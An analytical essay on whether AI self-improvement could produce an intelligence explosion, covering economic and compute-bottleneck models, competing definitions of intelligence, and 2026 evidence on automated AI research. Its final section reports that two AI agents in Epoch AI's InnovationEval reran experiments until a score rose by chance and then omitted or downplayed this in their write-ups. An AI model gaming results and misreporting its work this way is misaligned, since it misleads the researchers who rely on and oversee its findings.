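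Other economists seem to contradict this, but the disagreement is about whether some work will always need people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti for the claim that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link. It adds that checking AI's work is the ultimate weak link, so even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% of essential human oversight would prevent a singularity. Tadepalli's formula also rules out endless acceleration if the 1% is permanent. Output could then reach at most 100 times the human-only level at σ = 0, and about 134,000 times at σ = 0.61.

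Models of the whole economy lead to a similar conclusion. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines and workers may depend on each other at any given level of automation, but growing stocks of data and capital keep expanding what machines can do, and economic growth can become explosive. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model of a network of innovating sectors, in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

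There is a real possibility that the solver will never be able to do some parts of AI research. Suppose a tenth of the research consists of decisions that nobody can turn into a machine-checkable score. Research output would then stay below 10 times human-only output at σ = 0, or below 366 times at σ = 0.61, however good the solver got at everything else. If λ is 0.6, a tenfold rise in research output would make progress about four times as fast, and the pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find. That would be an enormous change for people working in AI, but it would fail the acceleration test. A solver that only gets better at the kinds of problem it already takes cannot keep an explosion going, so people or other programs would have to keep finding ways to score new kinds of research.

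To raise research output a thousandfold, AI could leave people with at most about 7% of the tasks if σ = 0.61, and 0.1% if σ = 0. For a millionfold rise, the limits are about 0.5% and one task in a million. Any real intelligence explosion would eventually end, so people might still have a noticeable share of the work when it did. But the longer it lasted, the closer the solver would come to doing everything that AI researchers do.

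The claim that an explosion doesn't need strong AI is therefore easiest to defend when applied to the explosion's start. As the explosion continues, the solver has to approach the breadth of strong AI, at least within research. It could still lack abilities that research doesn't use. But the last research tasks to be automated are probably decisions about what to work on, and these may well draw on abilities that are useful far outside research.

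### Measuring the two returns

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent AI progress. The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, so the returns are 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the next round.

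The task share is harder to measure, because no public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power for training.

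Converting the time horizon into a share of tasks requires knowing how research work is divided between short and long tasks. Tadepalli fits a curve to 96 of METR's test tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. On that curve, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Each doubling of cumulative research then shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about elevenfold. The task-share returns are 3.45.

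Both central estimates are above 1, but their 95% intervals include values below 1. The interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52 for the efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for the task-share returns. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with random values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Slow efficiency gains alone prevented an explosion in 37%, slow growth in the task share alone prevented one in 7%, and both conditions failed in the remaining 7%.

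The 49% is the share of simulations that produced an explosion, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of one. The simulations draw their inputs from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, so another reasonable choice of distributions would give a different figure. The distribution for efficiency gains combines four estimates, implying anything from about 9% a year to more than a tripling. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the highest estimate, because it is the only one that measures the cost of running models, and a sixth to each of the others. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains did. The 49% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves. Knowing that speed exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome in the model,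 compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

The figures also cover different periods, with the one for research staff covering the time since late 2022 and the main one for efficiency covering April 2024 to November 2025.

The task-share estimate seems more reliable than the efficiency estimate, but its curve is determined by only 15 of the 96 tasks, those that took people more than four hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over only about 30% of the remaining work, and the central estimate of the returns falls from 3.45 to about 1.4. If σ were also 0, the estimate would be about 0.5, well below the threshold.

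A more basic problem is that the method measures difficulty only by how long a task takes. METR's tasks are scored automatically, have a clear scope and need little outside context, so they resemble the problems the solver already takes. Seeing that a project is not worth continuing may take someone only a minute, which makes it an easy task on this scale, yet it may be one of the last that AI learns to do. If such judgements make up a fixed part of research, the human-only share will stop shrinking however fast the time horizon grows. This problem also weakens the result that Tadepalli considers more robust, that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations.

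The model leaves out fully automated research and treats superhuman judgement about what to study as only a gain in efficiency. Both choices make an explosion look less likely. The model also leaves out two possible obstacles, the computing power needed to train new models and the computing power needed for experiments, so the 49% figure rests on the assumption that neither will stop the loop.

### Computing power for experiments

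An AI researcher with a new idea usually has to test it by training a model, and training takes computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, a laboratory could end up with millions of automated researchers waiting for machine time. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask to what extent more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

Whitfill and Wu again use an elasticity of substitution, this time between computing power for research and the work of researchers, human or automated. If it is above 1, careful thought can replace experiments, and an explosion depends only on whether the workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. If it is below 1, computing power caps research effort even when AI does all the thinking. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as technology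 advanced. They consider that fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

One estimate of the elasticity uses figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, these figures give an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that computing power is not a serious bottleneck.

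But the largest models were growing too, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate that counts only experiments near the size of the largest models. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. Their model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve almost nothing.

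Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate based on large experiments badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure from Epoch AI, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but such a wide gap shows how little outsiders know. The more optimistic estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated, and fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and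 Wu used another method. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is just on the other side of the threshold.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the limits that such elasticities imply for the speed of AI progress. If the estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing applied to AI research, progress on the same chips could never be more than about six times as fast as today. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Forethought finds a limit below ten implausible because an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, run them on smaller models, stop the unpromising ones early and speed up all the software involved. Most of these options have no real equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

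Forethought also points out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the supply of experiments is not fixed. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and their number does not rise because the largest models grow too. Forethought answers that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. If these experiments were the true bottleneck, progress should have slowed. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the objection, but it is less informative about a loop with fixed hardware, because total computing power and the number of researchers were both rising throughout those years.

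The solver has the same problem on a small scale, because it has to test every revision. A cleverer version could discard bad ideas before testing them. It could also learn to predict its score on all three hundred test problems from thirty well-chosen ones, though the prediction will sometimes be wrong. Either method would replace some computing with thinking, and the dispute is about how far this can go.

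The answer may also change as the loop runs. In a reply to comments on the research, Whitfill suggests that the elasticity could fall over time, so an explosion might begin and then fizzle out once the elasticity dropped below 1. Forethought likewise expects computing power to matter more in the late stages than in the early ones. It estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware, though this is a tentative judgement rather than the output of a model.

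### Narrow gains and broad gains

Even if progress accelerates despite these bottlenecks, the acceleration might be confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's abilities in nursing or diplomacy improved at the same pace as before.

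Some research could still need people if making models larger is enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but other skills also need data that is hard to get. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Whatever makes a program good at improving algorithms would probably help with mathematics and ordinary programming too. A computer can check the answers in all these areas, so the solver would benefit from the narrow gains almost by definition.

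Economic forecasts can be modest for a related reason. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* reports Daron Acemoglu's 2025 estimate that AI will raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He lowers this to less than 0.53% because many tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for a machine to learn from. Those are also the tasks the solver cannot take. Even if the forecast is right, a narrow acceleration could still proceed inside a few laboratories while most other work changed slowly.

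AI may also help with only some parts of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues show that this could produce a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows. The gain from AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training kernel was limited in this way, because the kernel took up only a small part of the training time. METR has seen signs of a similar pattern in an experiment where AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements early and then gained little from further spending.

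Progress on narrow tasks can also lead to broader abilities. A system optimizing only its benchmark scores might discover, for example, how to make a model learn a new skill from a handful of examples and keep learning while in use. Such a model could then learn nursing or diplomacy from far less data. Cunningham and colleagues mention this possibility but do not estimate how likely it is.

A narrow explosion would best fit the claim about the solver, because it would be runaway progress without strong AI. How long it could last depends on whether a system can learn to choose promising research directions by practising only on scored problems.

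## Whether more capability means more intelligence

Even if the solver's progress did run away, at least within AI research, a critic could accept every measurement of it and still deny that it was an intelligence explosion. The solver might become more and more capable without becoming more intelligent, just as a pocket calculator beats every mathematician at long division without anyone considering it intelligent.

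According to this argument, an intelligence explosion requires intelligence to grow. The solver's loop keeps whatever raises its score, so it selects for capability, meaning what the solver can do. Since capability can grow while intelligence stays the same, a runaway loop could produce an explosion only of capability, or of technology.

On the critic's view, a machine could be intelligent, but a rising score would not show that it was. The critic need not agree with Searle that running a program is never enough for understanding. The first two steps are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the third, whose truth depends on what intelligence is.

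### Performance across many environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each step, the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins both coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess. The agent doesn't need the game explained, because it can tell from the reward how well it is doing.

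An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is a weighted sum of its performance in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, and E contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 20 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 30 bits.

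Environments can't all have equal weight because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but intelligence tests count 10 as correct.

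By this measure IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned the most reward after each observation. So the critic is right that capability in one field can grow enormously and add almost nothing to intelligence, but on this account capability in enough fields is intelligence.

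The solver would get a low rating because it needs a scoring program that it can run on one candidate answer after another. The coin game provides only wins and losses as the tosses happen. The solver's improvements might not raise its rating much. Timetabling and programming tasks have small weights because their descriptions are long, so a rise from 61 points to 90 on them would be like an improvement to Deep Blue. The rating would rise much more if the solver learned to handle thousands of simple games it had never seen.

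This verdict depends heavily on the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, there is no obvious reason to give simple environments the largest weights. Someone who weighted environments by how much people want the problems solved would rate the solver far higher, and would see its intelligence grow with its scores. (Nobody can calculate Υ exactly under the original weights, because no program can compute K.)

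### Learning and competence

Legg and Hutter also ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster but makes mistakes that an adult would avoid. Legg and Hutter conclude that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it eventually may take little intelligence, since trying a vast number of answers might be enough. Intelligence seems to depend on how quickly someone learns. This makes it harder to call the solver intelligent, because it works largely by trying vast numbers of answers.

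François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC tests of reasoning, defines intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, describes this as how efficiently someone can acquire a new skill or adapt to an unexpected environment. A fair comparison between systems must account for what each knew at the start, how much experience it has had, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how far the new tasks differ from familiar ones.

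These allowances are necessary because high skill at a task can come from prior knowledge or training data that developers supply. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, points out that unlimited amounts of either can hide how poorly a system handles anything new. Two solvers might both average 80 points on timetables, one after practising on three hundred schools and the other after practising on three million. They would be equally capable, but on Chollet's account the first would be more intelligent. A rising score therefore shows growing intelligence only if extra practice does not explain the rise. Ord notes that computing power could count as an input too.

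The solver could still become more intelligent in Chollet's sense if later versions needed less practice to master a new kind of problem. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues came close to testing this in their hyperagent experiments. Evolved agents had a head start in building a mathematics grader, which looks like a gain in learning. The gain was modest, because agents that started from scratch nearly caught up in the longer run.

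The dialogue's main speaker accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. An example from Drexler supports this doubt. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming long-term memories, the scientist could keep solving hard problems without learning anything lasting from them, and people would still recognise the scientist's intelligence. Chollet could reply that working out an unfamiliar problem within an hour is itself a kind of learning, but the example shows that people also use the word "intelligence" for what someone can already do.

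Drexler concludes that the word "intelligence" covers two separate things, the ability to learn and competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being competent. The two are hard to separate in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them by using a learning algorithm to produce a fixed program that then works without learning. Drexler criticizes Good and Bostrom for defining their superhuman machines by competence alone, which leaves out the ability to learn.

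Between revisions, the solver is competent but does not learn. Its 63-point version solves its thousandth timetable the same way as its first. Any learning happens in the loop that tests revisions and keeps the better ones. Drexler regards general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and the program that develops a capability need not be the one that ends up with it. By his standard, the solver's loop learns but is not generally intelligent, because it develops only capabilities that somebody has written a score for. A laboratory of the solver and the people who write its scores would come much closer to general intelligence.

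### Faster thinking and more workers

Some of the solver's improvements would only make it faster. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) asks whether a program is more intelligent than a slower one that responds identically to every input. The formula for Υ implies that the faster program is not more intelligent, because Υ does not depend on how much computing an agent uses.

However, speed can change behaviour. Hutter imagines a simulated world full of intelligent inhabitants. If the whole world runs faster, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts and surroundings speed up together. If only one inhabitant speeds up, she has more time to think between events and should make better decisions, though perhaps only up to a point, since she has no more information than before. Some tasks also have a best possible strategy, so a program that already plays noughts and crosses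 perfectly would make the same moves on a faster computer, only sooner.

The solver works to a time limit, so a version that runs twice as fast can examine twice as many candidates and will often return a better answer. If it already finds the best answer, extra speed only shortens the wait. Hutter therefore distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level. He thinks an intelligence explosion is implausible on fixed computing resources, even with better algorithms. He gives no calculation for this, and in later models, whether one can happen on fixed resources depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

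The critic has a better argument against those later models, because most of them treat greater efficiency as a larger number of AI researchers with the same ability. Ord points out that this is a model of an efficiency explosion or, more precisely, a "labour explosion", rather than an intelligence explosion. He still considers such models useful as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and the fastest route would presumably combine gains in efficiency and intelligence.

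More labour helps only with tasks that at least one of the workers can do. Ord doubts that systems built and trained as they are today would succeed in areas where no algorithm can rate the quality of an answer, even with unlimited computing power. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a program can verify, and performance may level off where answers can't be verified. The solver has the same limitation, so it could become enormously more efficient and still be unable to tell a promising research question from a dull one.

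### Putting intelligence on a scale

Two people could agree on which of any two systems is more intelligent and still disagree about whether intelligence is accelerating. Ord illustrates this with Elo chess ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about ten to one. If chess programs gained 400 points every decade, their ratings would grow linearly, but their odds against a fixed opponent, based on the same games, would grow exponentially, rising tenfold every decade.

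Reliability is a clearer example of the problem. A program that gets 90% of its tasks right makes a mistake about once every ten tasks. At 99% it makes one about every hundred, and at 99.9% about every thousand. At 100% the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, although the program has only stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind. A finite-time singularity in one measure can therefore be an ordinary improvement in another. Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this, so even an infinite time horizon would not show that a system was as intelligent as a person.

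Hutter makes a similar point about Υ, which cannot exceed 1. AIXI has the highest possible Υ. It is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, and no computer could run it. If a program's intelligence I rises towards a maximum of 1, the quantity 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, but Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion. A maximum doesn't rule out dramatic change either, because people may be far below it, and a tiny advantage might still decide who wins among agents close to it.

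The choice of scale can change the result of the acceleration test. Ord shows that switching to a logarithmic scale cannot create or remove a singularity, but it can turn faster-than-exponential growth into something slower. Efficiency has a natural scale, because doubling it doubles the number of workers that the same computers can run. There is no agreed scale for intelligence, so there may be no definite answer to whether it is accelerating. The critic can reasonably ask about intelligence, but efficiency and research output are much better things to measure.

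### Getting better at improvement

One can also avoid defining intelligence in general and ask only how good a system is at producing a better system. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) does this by counting the work involved. He defines a system's grasp of a task as the performance it can reach with different amounts of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. A chess expert may understand a position almost at once, while a novice has to calculate for a long time. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by "grind", which means doing a lot of work.

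When the task is to build a successor, a system shows positive recursive gain if it helps produce the successor and the successor can then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work. Suppose the solver's 61-point version has to test 100 revisions to find one that is two points better. There has been recursive gain if the 63-point version needs to test only 80 to gain another two points, but not if it needs to test 120, even though the score is still rising. Sunehag counts a process as recursive self-improvement only when such gains continue from one system to the next, which is stricter than requiring each system to help produce the next.

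His measure differs from Υ, which ignores how much computing the agent does, and from Chollet's, which concerns how efficiently an agent acquires a skill more than how efficiently it uses it. The word "comparable" raises the problem of scale again, because going from 63 to 65 points may be harder than going from 61 to 63. Sunehag requires a fixed evaluator for the improvements, which somebody still has to choose.

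Progress can speed up without any recursive gain, that is, without systems getting better at improving their successors. If laboratories keep adding people and machines, improvements may arrive faster even though each takes more work than the last. Sunehag cites GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which recorded 7.38 billion code submissions in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Developers and AI agents increasingly produced this code together, and some of it becomes training material for later models, adding to the resources that can make research faster.

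That explanation does not apply on fixed hardware. If the same computer finds comparable improvements in less and less time, it must be finding them in fewer steps. A solver that passed the acceleration test would therefore have to keep getting better at one intellectual task, improving solvers, instead of just trying more candidates. This partly answers the critic, although the skill might not extend to other tasks. The skill also cannot keep increasing forever for improvements of a fixed size. If the first improvement takes a hundred steps, Sunehag's argument allows at most ninety-nine successive reductions. After that, the system can show further recursive gain only by making larger improvements or using different information.

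The Darwin Gödel Machine has not passed this test. Its agents became better at making improvements, but its results do not show that later gains took less work than earlier ones.

### Can one do without a definition?

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to sidestep the question in 2010. As Hutter reports, he argued that something like intelligence exists, that many cognitive capacities correlate with it, and that these capacities might explode, so intelligence might too. If AI became vastly better at science, planning and invention, it would hardly matter whether everyone agreed on a definition of intelligence.

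This works well if the capacities grow together, but a correlation found among people need not hold among machines. People who are good at mental arithmetic may also tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning, while a calculator can only do arithmetic. The solver would improve most on problems with a machine-checkable score, so the correlation in people is a poor guide to whether its other abilities would improve too. Hutter mostly agrees with Chalmers but adds that the argument reveals little about what a society of extremely intelligent beings would be like.

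In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would drop intelligence from the discussion for a different reason. They argue that understanding AI's effects requires thinking about power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as people who lived thousands of years ago, but technology has given them far more power, and AI could add to it. A highly capable system need not be powerful, because people can decide what it controls.

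The solver fits this description well. A perfect timetable has no effect until a school adopts it, so better timetables give the solver no power, though they may help the school. Better training methods would give power to the laboratory that owned the solver. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach helps in judging who could do what with AI, and it supports the critic's preference for calling the process an explosion of technology. It helps less in predicting whether the loop will accelerate, because a solver with no power can still discover a training method that makes the next solver better, provided people use it.

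### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a test meant to measure how well AI handles unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so blindly trying everything earns little.

A score on such a test can depend on more than the model. Suppose the same language model scores 60% with one harness and 95% with another.

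A harness is the program that runs a language model and connects it to its task. The model only takes in text or images and produces text. For a game, the harness gives the model the current state, passes the model's move to the game and returns the result. It also controls how much of the earlier play the model sees, since a model can take in only a limited amount at once. In the example, suppose the first harness is the same for every company's models, while the model's own developer designed the second to make better use of the limited input.

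Neither score measures the model alone, because a model cannot play without a harness. The 60% is more useful for comparing the model with other companies' models, while the 95% better shows what the whole system can do when the harness suits the model. Sunehag recommends choosing a system boundary, which specifies which parts belong to the system, and keeping it fixed throughout a comparison. If the system is only the model, nothing improved between the two tests, but if it also includes the harness, the second system was much more capable.

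Whether it was also more intelligent depends on what the harness contributed. If the harness contained advice about these particular games, its designers had supplied some of the skill, and Chollet would not give the system credit for that part. If it only let the model keep useful notes, removing it would be more like taking away a person's notebook during a long exam. We can't tell from the two scores which was the case. Running the same harness on unfamiliar tasks of a different kind would be more informative, since general note-taking should help there and advice about the games should not.

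The same question arises for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved by rewriting the program around an unchanging language model. If intelligence belongs only to the model, nothing became more intelligent during the eighty turns. But the program found its better harness itself, so that harness would be part of its self-improvement, unlike the one engineers supplied in the made-up example.

A rise in scores from one model to the next would also be ambiguous. Even with the same harness, the newer model might score higher because it learns better or because it was trained on many similar games. Still, high scores on games without instructions would count against the claim that AI improves only on tasks whose rules people explain to it in advance.

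ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as learning as efficiently as humans do, not as automating most valuable work. Even a perfect score on one kind of game would not show that a system meets this definition, because the test is too narrow.

### Where the distinction matters

The accounts of intelligence disagree most about improvements that do not carry over to new kinds of problem. The solver might make three different revisions. One halves the time it takes to find the same answers, another stores the solutions to ten thousand timetables, and a third introduces a search method that needs less practice on any unfamiliar kind of problem.

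| Account | Same answers in half the time | Ten thousand stored timetables | Less practice on new kinds of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | No change | Almost no change | More intelligent |
| Chollet | Depends on whether computing time counts | No change | More intelligent |
| Drexler | Same competence, sooner | More competent, no better at learning | Better at learning |
| Sunehag | Better grasp | Better grasp of timetables only | Less work to acquire new capabilities |

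Whether to call the first revision an increase in intelligence is mostly a question of wording. Either way, it produces the same answers at half the cost, and a laboratory could use the savings to run twice as many copies. The name "labour explosion" matters only if someone assumes that the extra copies can do tasks that no copy could do before.

The other two revisions might raise the solver's average on the three hundred test problems by the same amount, but the new search method would then help it design a training method, while the stored timetables would not. AI research keeps producing new problems, so a solver that improves only by storing solutions will stall unless people keep supplying more solutions.

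Transfer can also be partial, as it was between the Darwin Gödel Machine's two benchmarks. Both consisted of programming tasks, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to subjects further from programming.

A better test would be to freeze several versions of the solver and then give them all a kind of problem that people devised after the freeze. Researchers would measure how many examples and how much computing each version needed to reach a given score. Each comparison would need a new kind of problem, because later versions could have practised on an old one. If newer versions needed steadily fewer examples and less computing, the critic's claim that only capability was growing would be very hard to maintain. If they improved only on familiar problems, the critic would be right, and the loop would probably depend on people for every new direction.

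Even a solver that passed every such test could still be limited to problems that somebody had stated and scored. Someone might refuse to call it intelligent because of that limit, which would prevent it from choosing its own research topics. Someone might also refuse because it had no goals, but a lack of goals would not by itself change how quickly it found better training methods once people asked for them.

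## What automated AI research has achieved so far

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the research work at the companies that build it, a far larger share than at the start of 2025. Models write code and run experiments that go into later models, so a self-improvement loop exists, although people still take part in it. Evidence from 2026 conflicts on whether progress as a whole has sped up. Neither the loop nor AI's larger share of the work shows that it has, because AI may be saving time on steps that never held the research back.

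Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. For now the most sensible answer is a whole company, including its staff, models and chips. AISI's *Technical primer* (UK AI Security Institute, 30 November 2026) describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

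### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic counted the lines reaching production that it could trace to Claude. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because the tracing has gaps and some of the other lines came from automatic generators rather than people. Anthropic's leaders had publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. *RSI Is the New AGI* mentions a similar claim by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also counted code that models had only co-authored.

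Who wrote the code doesn't reliably show who did the thinking, because an engineer who chooses the problem, rejects two attempts and accepts the third has contributed a great deal without writing any code. Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but conceded that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware points out that these figures are unaudited and that the company released them days after filing to go public.

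Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, comes closer to measuring research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI devised. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but had not reached AL5 in any area. To reach AL5, it would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use.

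Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other work records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. The index measures how people and Claude divide the work, not how fast it goes. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did all of it instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from tasks on which Claude collaborates but does not lead.

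That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set its priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks counted as agent successes still needed human intervention.

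OpenAI also scores its models on research tasks such as finding faults in research systems, improving training recipes and helping to improve another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for its predecessor GPT-5.5, according to *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so the 57.9% can't be read as a pass rate or as progress towards full automation. Ramez Naam is less hopeful about OpenAI's evidence in *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (2026). He finds that the company's chart of results on real research tasks is flat. If he is right, models may be improving at the components of research without improving at the research OpenAI actually does.

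### What agents manage on their own

Anthropic gives every new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. A self-improving problem solver could be given this problem without reformulation. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

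The figure of 52 is useful only for comparing models, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time is probably a better guide to how much such skill improves code that engineers have already tuned.

A more open-ended test, also from April 2026, concerned whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were measured as the share recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings, recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment,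 but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents also had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the researchers, and their result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It took 129 moments from real research sessions at which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. But on 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement from one model to the next may be real, but the test does not show that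 Claude has better research judgement than the staff.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a harder task, Epoch AI's InnovationEval. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a new way of training a language model after its main training phase. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method that people had invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from the first idea to the analysis.

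Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous count, but it made training much slower and seemed to copy older techniques. The figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for the extra time and excluded gains outside the rules. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results, yet Sol did not mention the reruns in its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

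Newer models whose training data probably included the human method still fell short of it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. This is only one task, and a hard one, because the human invention was good enough to publish. But misleading write-ups like these slow research in general, because somebody has to check every result before anyone can build on it.

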